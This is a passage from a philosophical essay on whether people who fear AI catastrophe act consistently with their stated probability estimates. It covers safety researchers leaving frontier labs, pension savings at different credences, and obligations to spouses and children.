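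Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the international report on AI safety, appealed to employees who prioritize safety as a group in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He grants that insiders have information and resources that the public lacks, but argues that their safety work isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main aim of making the next model easier to ship. This doesn't show that the race would be slower without them. Bengio also has an interest in the answer, since he invites them to join efforts like LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safer AI. His case may be strongest when applied to the whole group. One resignation changes little, but a company might struggle to replace most of its safety staff, just as Kitcher's laboratory director could make a difference by moving a whole team.

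Bengio adds that no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable. Taken literally, this would apply at the sceptics' 0.12% as well as at 20%, so nobody would need an estimate to follow it. A safety researcher who followed it would still have to judge whether she reduces the risk more from inside a company or from outside.

Some people act without settling on a probability of catastrophe. Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in 2026 and immediately announced that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety, because he feared extinction and doubted that the kind of mathematics he enjoyed had much future. Gowers agreed to advise Tsimerman's new institute, though he was less worried than Tsimerman. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) says that he didn't know how worried he ought to be, and that he knew many very intelligent people disagreed with him.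 This is a sensible way to treat disagreement among peers. Spending a few hours on an advisory panel is worthwhile even if the probability of catastrophe is quite low, and it may also help him estimate that probability better.

### When a gap is a bad sign

Outsiders often infer what people believe from how they act. Goedecke describes people who thought AI researchers couldn't really expect a disaster, because anyone who did would be bombing data centres instead of posting online. This inference is poor, because a person can fear AI and also think that violence is wrong and would make things worse.

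The investor Azeem Azhar proposed a gentler test. In remarks quoted by SiliconANGLE, he said that if Anthropic was intellectually honest, the risk should appear in the document it files before selling shares to the public. Leaving it out would have looked bad, but lawyers put all sorts of remote dangers into such documents to protect a company from lawsuits, so including it proves little about what anyone at Anthropic believes.

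Coxon gave up more than most when he left Anthropic two months before his shares were due to vest, while the company was preparing to sell shares at a very high valuation, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A commentary in Fortune (2026) praises him for backing his words with his own money. The sacrifice is good evidence that he wasn't trying to get rich from the warning, but it doesn't show whether his credence is 10% or 60%, and a colleague who kept her shares may be just as sincere. For Hubinger, better evidence comes from Benton, whom he used to manage. Benton says that Hubinger means what he says and had been working on these problems for almost a decade, since long before there was money in them.

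A gap between what someone says and does is reasonable if her conduct would make sense at the credence she states. A researcher who says 20% and puts 28.6 into her pension has no gap to explain, but one who says 95% and saves a third of her income does. She may have a generous employer or a cautious husband, or she may be acting out of habit, like people who smoke even though they know it kills. She may also be saving based on an all-things-considered estimate much lower than 95%. That is a good explanation if she told her audience that the 95% was only her independent impression. If she gave a minister the 95% without saying so and used the lower figure for her pension, she was asking the public to make sacrifices for a belief when she wouldn't make them herself.

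Exceptions that all suit her are a worse sign. Suppose she says AI will probably kill everyone, but keeps a job she thinks makes this more likely, plans an ordinary retirement and can't name anything that would make her resign. Perhaps she only endorses the catastrophe picture, in Fleisher's sense, and would do better to say so. Or she may believe it but not feel it yet. Coxon told TIME that it takes time to absorb emotionally that there is a decent chance of the whole thing going wrong, and he regrets some of the work he did in the meantime.

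A perfect match between belief and conduct can be a bad sign too. Bengio writes that for years he played down the dangers of AI because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He had adjusted his beliefs to fit his work, so there was no hypocrisy for others to notice. Someone who puts the chance of extinction above 10% and still works at an AI company at least lets other people see the tension and question it.

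### A family that didn't sign up

The researcher's savings aren't entirely her own business if other people depend on them. Suppose her husband agrees with the sceptics. If she saves too much and the catastrophe comes, they will have missed a few holidays, but if she saves too little and it doesn't, he will be short of money in old age because of an opinion he never held. His position is much like that of the patient of Christensen's two disagreeing doctors.

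If the wife's estimate is 20%, the couple can settle this easily: each could control half of the income and save according to their own estimate. She would save 14.3 and he would save 16.7, for a total of 31.0, the same as if they had applied the arithmetic compromise to the whole income. If her estimate were 95%, she would save only 1.2 from her half, for a total of 17.9. He would then have to either support her in old age or watch her live on almost nothing, so he has a fair claim to a say in her half as well.

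Children can't agree to such an arrangement. A parent who doesn't save for their education because she expects AI to make it pointless is betting with their future, and if she is wrong, they will find out at an age when the loss is hard to make up. She could instead keep the money in an account that the family can use for something else if she is right. She would give up some holidays now, but the children would still have money for their education if she is wrong.

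Duties to a family can also be a reason to change one's work. Bengio says he changed the direction of his because he couldn't bear to leave his children's and grandchildren's future to chance. A parent who resigns from an AI company for the same reason may give up shares that would have paid for her children's education, so she has reason to discuss the decision with her family first.
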